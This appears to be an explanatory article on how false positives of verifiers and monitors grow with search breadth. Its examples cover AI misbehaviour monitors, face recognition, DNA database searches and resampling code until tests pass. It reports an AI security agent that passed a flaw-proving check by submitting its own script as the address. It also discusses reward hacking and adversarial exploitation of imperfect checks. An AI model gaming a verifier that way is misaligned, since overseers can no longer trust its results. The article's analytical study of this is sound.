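# How verifier and monitor false positives scale with the number of candidates searched

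## False positives when many candidates are checked

A false positive is an item that a test wrongly accepts or flags. Even if a test rarely makes this mistake, most of the items it accepts or flags can be false positives when genuine cases are rare and enough items are tested. Doctors face this problem when they screen healthy people for uncommon diseases, as do particle physicists when they scan thousands of histograms for signs of a new particle. It now occurs throughout work on AI, because software produces millions of answers, action logs and suspected security flaws that other software has to sort.

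If a company keeps ten million transcripts of its AI agents' work and 1 in 100,000 records real misbehaviour, 100 transcripts are bad. A program that catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is true. For half the alarms to be true, the engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags to about 9 in a million, about 110 times lower than 0.1%. Catching more of the bad transcripts would hardly help, because a program that caught all 100 would still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

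### Base rate, error rates and precision

A candidate is one item that a checker examines, such as an answer, a transcript, an agent's action, a suspected flaw or a database entry. The search breadth, N, is the number of candidates. A verifier is a checker that accepts or scores answers. Unit tests, for example, run a program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A monitor is a checker that reads what an AI system does and flags suspected misbehaviour. A candidate is genuine if it is what the checker looks for, which means a correct answer for a verifier and real misbehaviour for a monitor.

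The base rate, p, is the share of candidates that are genuine. The true positive rate, t, is the share of genuine candidates that the checker accepts or flags, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of non-genuine candidates that it accepts or flags. Both usually depend on a threshold: the checker gives each candidate a score, somebody chooses a cut-off, and lowering the cut-off raises t and f together. Precision is the share of accepted or flagged candidates that are genuine:

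precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The ratio of true flags to false ones, t/f × p/(1 − p), is easier to work out mentally. For the transcripts, t/f is 900 and p/(1 − p) is about 1 in 100,000, which gives about 0.009 true flags for every false one.

Names for these rates vary. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI misbehaviour monitors, reports a miss rate, which is 1 − t, and a false alarm rate, which is f. Other writers use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 − precision. For the transcripts, f is 0.1% and 1 − precision is above 99%, so it is worth checking which rate is meant whenever a vendor or a paper quotes a single figure.

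Judging a test by t and f while ignoring p is what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied this point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so that p is 2 in 100,000. A detector that missed nothing and had an f of 1 in 100,000 would reach a precision of 66%. Lowering t from 1 to 0.7 reduces precision only to 58%, but raising f to 1 in 1,000 with t still at 1 reduces it to about 2%. The intrusion counts were assumptions, not measurements, but with any plausible counts intrusions would still be rare enough for f to limit precision.

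Measured error rates for AI checkers are often far worse than those in these examples. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers and calculated their precision at a base rate of 2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision of the independent tools, at about 16%. It caught 48% of the invented references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% but wrongly flagged 16%, so its precision was only about 10%. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% but wrongly flagged 70%, which made its flags hardly more informative than picking references at random. Kim and colleagues point out that the ratio of the two rates, t/f, determines how the tools rank, while their absolute precision also depends on the base rate.

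A published precision therefore means little without its base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can foresee misconduct from an unfinished record of actions, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. It sets a standard it describes as lenient, with at most 25% of bad cases missed and a precision of at least 70%, but none of the tested models met it. A monitor that caught exactly 75% of bad cases would meet the standard with an f of about 2.8%. If the same monitor were run on the ten million transcripts, where 1 in 100,000 is bad, about one alarm in 3,700 would be true.

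### Four quantities that respond differently to N

Checking more candidates increases some measures of false positives but not others. The table uses t = 0.9 and f = 0.001 throughout.

| N | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one, if no candidate is genuine | Precision, with p fixed at 1 in 100,000 | Precision, with one genuine candidate at every N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.9% | 90% |
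| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.9% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The expected number of false positives, N(1 − p)f, grows in proportion to N. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a 1968 survey in which the physicist Rosenfeld estimated that particle physics produced at least 100,000 "potential bumps" a year, each a spot in a histogram where a new particle might appear. Chance alone produces a bump four standard deviations high about once in 32,000 tries, so the field could expect about three false ones a year. At five standard deviations, the threshold physicists still use for announcing a discovery, it could expect one in 35 years. Physicists also had some idea of the false positive rate f when people judged histograms by eye. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's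 real histogram among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first time an experimenter tried it, two of the fakes seemed to show a significant bump, while the real histogram did not.

When all N candidates are non-genuine and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which rises quickly toward 1 as N grows. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates that, at the 5% error rate customary in much of science, this chance is over 64% for twenty tests and over 99% for a hundred. It is the right measure when even one error is unacceptable, but a poor one when some errors are expected. Grosso and colleagues give the example of twenty claimed discoveries of which one is false, so an error has occurred but only 5% of the claims are wrong. Statisticians call the expected proportion of claimed discoveries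 that are false the false discovery rate, and have procedures for capping it.

If the base rate p, true positive rate t and false positive rate f stay the same, precision does not depend on the number of candidates searched, N. A search of a billion candidates returns more false positives than a search of a thousand, but they make up the same proportion of the results.

The chance that a single chosen candidate is wrong depends on how it was chosen. If it is a random flagged candidate, or the first one that passes, the chance is 1 − precision. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the precision formula as the upper limit on accuracy when sampling until acceptance, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) states that drawing more samples cannot lower the verifier's false positive probability. If the chosen candidate is the highest scorer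 out of N, the chance depends on more than p, t and f at one threshold.

### Flagging everything and picking one winner

When a checker flags everything above a threshold, someone has to review the flags, and that work grows with N. At ten minutes an alarm, the 10,000 false alarms from the transcripts would take about 1,700 hours to review, roughly a year of one person's time. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson argued that people also lose faith in an alarm well before half of its signals are false, and then ignore the true ones too.

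When a search returns only the highest-scoring of ten thousand answers, the harm from searching more widely is easy to miss. The winning score tends to overstate the answer's quality because it reflects both real quality and lucky error. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration by Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. No single estimate is biased, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85. The average highest estimate rises to 1.54 with ten such options and 3.24 with a thousand.

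Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove an upper bound on how far the winning candidate's score overstates its quality when scoring errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The part of the bound that depends on the number of candidates, K, grows slowly, as the square root of log K, so going from ten candidates to ten thousand doubles it.

The winner can still be a good choice when its score overstates its quality. In the simplest model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the score is true quality plus random noise, so a high score probably reflects a lot of both. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score is noise at any N. The other half is real and keeps growing as N increases. Picking the highest score becomes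 a problem when errors at the extreme scores are larger or more common than this model allows.

### When a wider search lowers precision

Since N does not appear in the formula, a wide search with poor precision must have changed p, t or f along the way.

The most common reason precision falls as more candidates are checked is that the number of genuine candidates stays fixed. A suspect appears in a police photograph database at most once, however many other faces the police add. The last column of the table shows this case, with precision dropping from 90% to under 1%. Axelsson expected the same for computer logs, because faster machines write more records without a matching increase in intrusions.

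Added candidates may also be less likely than the earlier ones to be what the search is looking for. Suppose the company's engineers first check the million transcripts they consider riskiest, and these contain 90 of the 100 bad ones. They get 81 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 7.5%. The remaining nine million transcripts yield 9 more true alarms and 9,000 more false ones. Overall precision falls back to 0.9%, but engineers deciding whether to check the remaining transcripts need the precision for those alone, which is 0.1%.

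The false positive rate f can also change with the candidates, as it did for the citation checkers. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references in the main test and 76% in a set of more recent papers. Rewording the prompt alone moved a model's f by 10 to 37 percentage points. Grosso and colleagues treat a particle classifier's two error rates, unlike its precision, as carrying over from one sample to another, which is reasonable when background events stay much the same.

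False positives become most serious when something shapes the candidates to pass the check. Dolan-Gavitt's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* describes agents at the security company XBOW that look for flaws in websites. To prove one kind of flaw, an agent had to supply a web address that made a browser run the agent's script. An ordinary program opened the address and looked for a pop-up from the script, but the programmers had forgotten to make it check what kind of address it was. One agent submitted an address that consisted of the script itself, which produces a pop-up whether or not the website has a flaw.

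An f measured on ordinary mistakes does not predict how often a verifier will accept candidates that exploit it. If a trick always works and 1% of non-genuine candidates use it, an f of 0.001 rises elevenfold to about 0.011, and it rises further as more candidates use the trick. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise, from adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent with other goals acts on the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excluded adversarial Goodhart from its results because the models of the time were too weak for it, and warned that its laws might break down once models became capable of it.

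Widening a search can also raise precision if the searcher uses the extra candidates to set a stricter threshold. Drug researchers use docking programs to estimate how well molecules fit a protein, and a laboratory can test only a limited number of the top scorers. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger library gave higher hit rates in the top range of scores, although the smaller campaign tested only 34 molecules, too few for a firm comparison. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* notes that larger libraries also contain more artifacts, which score well because of weaknesses in the scoring. A stricter threshold therefore helps if t/f keeps rising at the top of the scale, but not if artifacts fill the top scores.

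### Correlated errors

Errors are independent when a mistake on one candidate does not change the chance of a mistake on another. Dependence between errors can change the chance of at least one false positive, but not the expected number. If a monitor with a false positive rate f of 0.001 checks 1,000 harmless transcripts and its errors are independent, it raises one false alarm on average and has a 63% chance of raising at least one. If the transcripts are such near copies that the monitor flags all of them or none, the average is still one, but there is a 0.1% chance of 1,000 false alarms and a 99.9% chance of none.

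Owen (2005) points out in *Variance of the number of false discoveries* that dependence between tests greatly affects the variance of the number of false positives. For the ten million transcripts, independent errors would usually keep the number of false alarms within about 200 of the average of 10,000. A correlation of only 0.001 between every pair of harmless transcripts would raise the standard deviation to about 10,000, as large as the average. A team with enough reviewers for the average would then have too little work on some days and too much on others.

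Correlation also means that N overstates the number of separate chances to be wrong. When the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson, it had scanned a wide range of possible masses, but neighbouring masses share much of the same data. Correcting for the search across the whole range multiplied the probability of a chance result by about 100 and reduced the significance from 5.9 to 5.1 standard deviations. Dividing the range more finely would not have increased that factor. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied automatic checkers of mathematics answers across 24,998 groups of eight answers to the same problem. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight verdicts equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Some of that correlation may come from the difficulty of the problems, which Xin did not separate from the shared form of the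 answers.

A second monitor with the same t and f could check the alarms from the ten million transcripts. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 81 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain, a precision of 89%. If it repeated half of the first monitor's false alarms, 5,000 of them would remain and precision would be 1.6%. Averaging the scores of several judges has the same weakness. Afrin and Shihab show that an error common to all judges remains in the average and cannot be detected from their scores alone.

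Language models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model. The study measured errors in answering, but a model that holds a misconception will presumably also accept it when checking another model's answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a strong second model from the same developer may be a weaker safeguard than its accuracy suggests.

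## Face and DNA databases

A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner performs one-to-one verification. It compares a new image with a stored one and decides whether they show the same person. Police searching for an unknown face among millions of mugshots use one-to-many identification, which compares one photograph with every photograph in a database, or gallery. In both cases, most programs give each pair of photographs a similarity score and declare a match if the score reaches a threshold. A search repeats this comparison for every person in the gallery, so each person added to the gallery adds another chance of error.

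### From one comparison to a whole gallery

The false match rate, FMR, is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts, so it is the false positive rate f for a single pair. A technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, shows how to get from there to the error rate of a search. For someone who is not in the gallery, the false positive identification rate, FPIR, is the chance that at least one of the N comparisons goes wrong. If the errors are independent, it follows the earlier formula for at least one false positive, with FMR in place of f:

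FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is well below 1, FPIR is close to N × FMR, so a gallery with ten times as many people makes a false positive about ten times as likely.

Apple gives the FMR of its Face ID phone lock as about 1 in a million, which is low enough for a phone that stores one face. At the same FMR, a search of 1.6 million faces would produce 1.6 false matches on average. The chance of no false matches is 0.999999^1,600,000, or about 20%, so about 80% of searches for people who are not in the gallery would return at least one false match. The table gives the same calculation for a list of 500 people and for five gallery sizes that NIST uses in its tests.

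| People in the gallery | FPIR if FMR is 1 in a million | FMR needed for an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 640,000 | 47% | 1 in 640 million |
| 1.6 million | 80% | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 3 billion |
| 6 million | 99.8% | 1 in 6 billion |
| 12 million | over 99.99% | 1 in 12 billion |

Even a short list produces false alarms if enough people walk past the camera. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk about NIST's tests, gives the example of a casino that compares 10,000 visitors a day with a list of 500 known cheats. With an FMR of 1 in a million, FPIR is 1 in 2,000 and the casino gets five false alarms a day. If one listed cheat came in each week and the software always recognized them, 1 alarm in 36 would be true. Grother also cites a real case, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system generated thousands of false matches,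 according to the Federal Trade Commission.

### What NIST measures

NIST tests programs on photographs their developers have not seen. Some searches are for people in the gallery, and failing to return the person is a miss. Others are for people who are not in the gallery, so any match above the threshold is a false positive. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) ran 331,201 searches of the second kind against mugshots of 12 million people, which required almost 4 trillion comparisons. A false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 400 corresponds to 828 false positives, or roughly one for every 5 billion comparisons. That rate per comparison is about 5,000 times lower than the one Apple gives for a phone.

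Such a strict threshold causes more missed matches. Without a threshold, the best programs failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches. At an FPIR of 1 in 1,000, the two best programs missed between 3% and 5%, and the other leading programs missed more than 8%. In most of the best programs' extra misses, the software must have ranked the right person first but with a score below the threshold. NIST (2019) had already found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones.

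Grother and colleagues compared galleries of 640,000 to 12 million people while holding FPIR at 1 in 100. Miss rates rose with gallery size, but they rose considerably more with the time between the two photographs, which was as long as 18 years. For the two best programs, misses rose only slightly as the threshold went up, until FPIR fell to about 1 in 400, and then rose steeply. These results come mostly from good mugshots. With photographs from self-service kiosks, where people often looked down or stood partly out of the frame, even the more accurate programs often had error rates above 20%.

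Programs have improved since. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC at an FPIR of 1 in 1,000. That is at most a twentieth of the best result of 2021, although the two figures may come from different galleries or kinds of photograph. NIST has also ranked programs at a slightly looser FPIR of 3 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. The largest gallery still holds 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier, announced in August that it had ranked first on that gallery and that its errors in a test with border photographs had fallen by more than 40% in a year.

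### Relatives, unequal error rates and adjusted scores

The formula assumes that everyone in the gallery is equally likely to be mistaken for the person in the photograph, but twins, siblings and unrelated lookalikes are much more likely to be. Grother and colleagues attribute part of the steep rise in misses to these similar faces. Their scores overlap with those of true matches whose photographs are old or blurred, so a threshold high enough to exclude the similar faces also excludes those true matches.

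Identical twins alone can set a floor on the false positive rate. About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, by Grother's figures. If a gallery contained a random tenth of the population, about 7 in every 10,000 searches for people outside it would encounter the person's own twin. Matching those twins would use up most of the 10 false positives that an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 allows. Some of the false positives in NIST's tests are also actually correct matches, because a few people appear in the mugshot records under two identities, so at strict enough thresholds the test partly measures labeling errors.

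False match rates also vary between groups of people. NIST therefore replaces the single FMR with a separate rate for each pair of groups. If the gallery contains n_j people from group j, and FMR_ij is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group j, the risk for someone in group i is approximately a sum over all the groups:

FPIR_i ≈ Σ_j FMR_ij × n_j

Grother gives the example of a gallery of 100,000 people, with 20,000 in one group and 80,000 in another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group, 1 in 10 million within the larger one, and zero between members of different groups. A search for someone who is not in the gallery has about a 20% chance of a false match if that person belongs to the smaller group, and 0.8% if they belong to the larger one. A thousand such searches for each group would give about 208 false matches, 200 of them in the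 smaller group. The total therefore depends on who is in the gallery and whom the operator searches for, as well as on the software.

Measured differences can be larger than in that example. At a threshold with a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000, one program from 2023 falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. In one-to-many tests, Grother set each program's threshold to give an FPIR of about 1 in 500 for women from Eastern Europe, and one program then had an FPIR of 1 in 16 for women from East Asia. Putting an average FMR into the formula would badly underestimate the risk for some people and overestimate it for others.

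A significant minority of programs depart from the formula by design, because they do not treat a search as N separate comparisons. Some of these adjust their scores so that FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST notes that this also reduces the differences between groups. The operator does not have to raise the threshold, but the adjustment cannot make two similar faces easier to tell apart. If it also lowers the scores of true matches, the program will miss more of them, just as it would with a higher threshold.

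### Why the best wrong match looks better in a larger gallery

Police investigators often use no score threshold. The software returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps eight, and a person decides whether any of them is right. A larger gallery changes who is on that list but not its length. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) compared galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people. Larger galleries tended to produce higher scores because they contained more people who resembled the one in the photograph.

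The best wrong match scores higher in a larger gallery for the same reason that the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. If strangers' scores followed a normal distribution, the best wrong match would average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean in a gallery of 500, 5.0 in a gallery of 1.6 million and 5.3 in one of 12 million. Real scores have more extreme values than a normal distribution because of relatives. A score or resemblance that would be remarkable for one randomly chosen stranger is therefore ordinary for the best match among 12 million.

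The person reviewing the list sees only the closest faces, which are also the hardest to tell apart. Grother reports that software is now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. A reviewer who accepts the top face because it looks right is therefore a weak check, since the resemblance that misled the software is likely to mislead the reviewer too. Grother's examples of wrongful arrests after such searches include Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. Grother also reports that if a search with Clearview AI's product returns no faces, the operator can lower the threshold and search again, and the faces that then appear become leads. Evidence from outside the photographs, such as where the person was on the day of the crime, is a better check because it does not depend on the resemblance.

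### The dispute over DNA searches

A DNA profile records which variants a person has at a set of places in the genome called markers. The random match probability is the chance that an unrelated person has the same profile, the equivalent of FMR for faces. When police already have a suspect whose profile matches DNA from the crime scene, an expert can give the court this probability. Statisticians have disagreed about what the expert should say when police had no suspect, searched a database of N profiles and found exactly one match.

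The US National Research Council first addressed the question in 1992. It recommended testing further markers after a match and telling the court only how rare the profile was at those new markers. In *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of its second report (1996), the council instead advised multiplying the random match probability by N. A probability of 1 in a million would become 1 in 10 after a search of 100,000 profiles. As with the face formula, the reason is that if nobody in the database left the sample, the chance of finding a match is at most N times the random match probability. A search of a large database can therefore easily produce a match that would be very unlikely in a test of one person.

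Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, rejected both the 1992 rule and the factor of N, which other writers had already proposed. They measured the evidence by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the suspect left the sample divided by its probability if somebody else did. If police tested the suspect for other reasons, a match is certain in the first case and has the random match probability in the second, so a random match probability of 1 in a million gives a ratio of a million. A database search that produces the same match also shows that the other N − 1 people do not match. This eliminates them as possible sources, so the ratio is slightly higher.

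They considered a database of everyone on earth. If a search of it found exactly one match and the laboratory had made no mistakes, that person would certainly be the source. Yet multiplying by N would make the evidence worthless, because the search was certain to find somebody. They also considered a suspect whom police had identified by other means. If the defence lawyer insisted on a database search and it found no further matches, the factor of N would weaken the case against the suspect, even though the search had only ruled out other possible culprits.

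They also argued that the order of the investigation should not matter. A doubtful eyewitness might lead police to a man whose DNA then matches, or the database might lead them to the man before a doubtful eyewitness turns up. The jury hears the same evidence either way, so it has no reason to weigh the DNA differently. Donnelly and Friedman, in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, later examined for lawyers whether and how courts should hear about such searches.

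According to *The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003), the statistician Stockmarr also used likelihood ratios in 1999 but reached the opposite conclusion. Both calculations can be correct because they compare different pairs of hypotheses. Balding and Donnelly ask whether this suspect left the sample, while Stockmarr asks whether anyone in the database did. Balding and Donnelly themselves showed that the likelihood ratio for the second question is smaller by a factor of N if everyone in the database is equally likely beforehand to be the source.

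The second question also starts from a higher probability, because before the search the source is far more likely to be somewhere in a database of N people than to be one named person in it. After a single match, the two hypotheses are equivalent, since everyone else in the database has been ruled out. The smaller likelihood ratio with the higher starting probability therefore gives the same final probability as the larger ratio with the lower starting probability. Combining the smaller ratio with the low starting probability of one named person is a mistake, because it counts the size of the database twice.

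### The case of John Puckett

In 1972 someone raped and murdered Diana Sylvester in San Francisco. *DNA matches aren't always a lock* (Felch and Dolan, 2008) reports that a 2004 search of California's offender database linked badly deteriorated DNA from the crime to John Puckett, who had a history of rape. No other physical evidence tied him to the crime, according to *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (Type Investigations, 2010). The jury heard that a random person had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching, and convicted him.

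The database held 338,000 profiles, according to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics*. Multiplying that by the chance that a single profile matches by coincidence gives 0.31, the number of coincidental matches to expect if the killer was not in the database. In that case, the chance that the search would point to at least one innocent person is about 26%.

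Neither that 26% nor the 1 in 1.1 million is the probability that Puckett was innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 million men could have been the killer, that all were equally likely before the DNA test, and that they included everyone in the database. By Balding and Donnelly's method, the odds that Puckett was the killer start at 1 to 2 million. The likelihood ratio is 1.1 million, which rises to about 1.32 million because the search cleared the other men in the database. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.66 to 1, or a probability of about 40% that he was the killer. If police had tested only Puckett, the probability would have been about 35%.

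Starting from the database gives the same result. The chance that it contained the killer was 17%, or odds of about 0.20 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.31, or about 3.3, and multiplying them again gives odds of 0.66 to 1. Under these assumptions, the evidence left Puckett more likely innocent than guilty, but a juror who mistook 1 in 1.1 million for the chance that he was innocent would have been almost certain of his guilt.

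The answer depends heavily on the other evidence. Prison Legal News reports that the rest of the case was Puckett's criminal record and his presence in the Bay Area at the time. If those facts made him 20 times as likely a culprit as the average man in the pool, the odds would rise to 13 to 1, a probability of about 93%. But none of the 28 sets of fingerprints from the scene matched him. Balding and Donnelly warned that the overall case may be much weaker after a database search, even though the DNA evidence is slightly stronger, because a suspect found this way often has little else against him.

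Many of the 338,000 people in the 2004 database would have been children in 1972, or not yet born, and police would have dismissed a match to one of them at once. The chance of a coincidental match to a plausible suspect was therefore below 26%, and the search ruled out fewer plausible alternative suspects than the calculation assumes. The DNA sample had only five and a half usable markers, too few for a search, so an analyst added two and a half more from traces too faint to be conclusive. If the search required a match at those as well, coincidental matches would have been rarer than the calculation implies, but a wrong reading could have excluded the real killer.

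Doubling the database by adding equally plausible men would not have made a lone match less reliable, because it would have doubled both the chance that the killer was in it and the expected number of coincidental matches. But adding thousands of offenders too young to have killed in 1972 would have lowered precision.

Laboratories do not treat every match from a search as final. Daily Journal's *Guilt by the Numbers* describes a program that compared more than a million Californian profiles every Sunday night and gave analysts a list of up to 50 potential matches. The analysts confirmed about nine in an average week. The council's 1992 rule required stronger confirmation, from markers that had not been used to find the suspect. Balding and Donnelly objected that some old or damaged samples have no further markers to test, so the rule would stop a prosecution despite strong evidence. The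 Sylvester sample, with five and a half clear markers, was one such sample.

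## Sampling answers until one passes the tests

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model given the same programming task twice will usually write two different programs. Resampling uses this variation by having the model write new programs from scratch until one passes every unit test or the model reaches its limit of N attempts. The passing program, if there is one, becomes the answer.

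Resampling can make a weak model look much stronger. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of reported faults in real software. With one attempt per fault, the model's fixes passed the tests for 15.9% of the faults. With 250 attempts, at least one fix passed for 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. But the benchmark also used these tests to score the fixes, so a wrong fix that passed them counted as a success.

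### The success formula and its ceiling

For a single task, the base rate p is the chance that a fresh attempt is correct. An attempt is correct and passes with probability a = tp, and it is wrong and passes with probability f(1 − p). The total chance that it passes is therefore s = tp + f(1 − p). If the attempt fails, the model tries again.

The model submits a correct program on attempt k if the first k − 1 attempts fail and attempt k is both correct and passes. The probability of that is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding up these probabilities for attempts 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is the chance of success:

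S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that at least one of N attempts passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the chance that a passing program is correct, which is the precision of the tests on this task. S_N approaches a/s but never exceeds it, so a/s is the precision ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the formula and shows that it also holds if the model makes all N attempts and submits a random one of those that passed.

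The table applies the formula to two tasks. The tests have t = 0.9 and f = 0.02 on both, but an attempt is correct 1 time in 20 on the easier task and 1 time in 1,000 on the harder one. Coverage is the chance that at least one of the N attempts is correct.

| Attempts allowed | Easier task: correct answer | Easier task: wrong answer | Easier task: coverage | Harder task: correct answer | Harder task: wrong answer | Harder task: coverage |
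|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 1.9% | 5% | 0.09% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34% | 14% | 40% | 0.8% | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 70% | 30% | 99% | 3.8% | 84% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 30% | over 99.9% | 4.3% | 96% | 63% |

The ceiling is 70% on the easier task and 4% on the harder one. A thousand attempts at the harder task will probably include a correct program, but a wrong one nearly always passes the tests first. On average, the first program to pass appears after about 48 attempts, and the first correct one after more than 1,100. To raise the harder task's ceiling to 70%, the programmers would have to reduce f from 0.02 to about 0.0004.

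Tests that reject correct programs also lower the ceiling if they accept some wrong ones. With f at 0.02, halving t to 0.45 lowers the easier task's ceiling from 70% to 54%. If the tests never accept a wrong program, rejecting some correct ones does little harm, because the model can keep trying, as Stroebl and colleagues point out. Tests that reject correct programs are common. Brown and colleagues ran the tests from CodeContests, a collection of programming competition problems, on solutions known to be correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed, in some cases because the problem allowed several outputs and the tests accepted only one. They also found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program.

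False positives matter much less when the model makes only a few attempts. Iyengar proved that they can lower the chance of success by at most N × f. For ten attempts at the easier task, that limit is 20 percentage points. The actual loss is 3 points, from 37% with an f of zero to 34%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p, t and f are the same for every attempt. These assumptions are reasonable when the model starts from scratch each time, but less so when it is shown which test failed and edits its program, because the edit may make the program pass that test without solving the task.

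### Why late answers are more often wrong

On a single task, raising the limit never lowers the chance of success, because each further attempt adds a positive term to the sum. The chance that a passing program is correct doesn't depend on how many attempts failed before it. On the easier task, that chance is 70% whether the program passes on attempt 2 or attempt 200.

When a model works through many tasks, however, needing many attempts suggests that a task is hard. Suppose half the tasks are like the easier one in the table and half are like the harder one. Among programs that pass on the first attempt, 46% are wrong. This share rises to 51% on the tenth attempt, 79% on the fiftieth and 93% on the hundredth. It rises even though f stays at 0.02, because the model has finished most of the easier tasks by the later attempts and most of the programs that still pass are answers to harder ones.

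Further attempts still add some correct answers, so a user who loses nothing from a wrong answer should let the model continue. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while more than c/(1 + c) of the programs that pass on that attempt are correct. For c = 1 this threshold is 50%, and in this example the model should stop after seven attempts.

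### What stricter tests revealed

Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured how often wrong programs pass the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with tests written by people. Other researchers had already added many tests to both, producing HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the added ones. They assumed that programs which passed everything were correct, so the true number of false positives may be higher.

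The models ranged from small open ones such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen to GPT-4o, among the strongest available in 2024. Most wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. One false positive was a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted a list of number words but dropped duplicates.

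The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear. A weak model may therefore never match a strong one. Several models could not reach GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

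Brown and colleagues had reported that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, could beat a single attempt by GPT-4o if it made enough attempts. They used competition problems with more thorough tests, and mathematical proofs, which the program Lean checks. Lean does not accept wrong proofs of the statement it is given, so the precision ceiling for proofs is 100%. The two findings are compatible because the limit that Stroebl and colleagues describe applies only when some wrong answers pass.

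### The best number of attempts

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best limit on attempts when wrong programs carry a penalty. They gave a correct program a value of 1, no answer a value of 0, and a wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and did not count computing time. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. At high enough penalties the best limit was zero, meaning the user should not ask the model at all.

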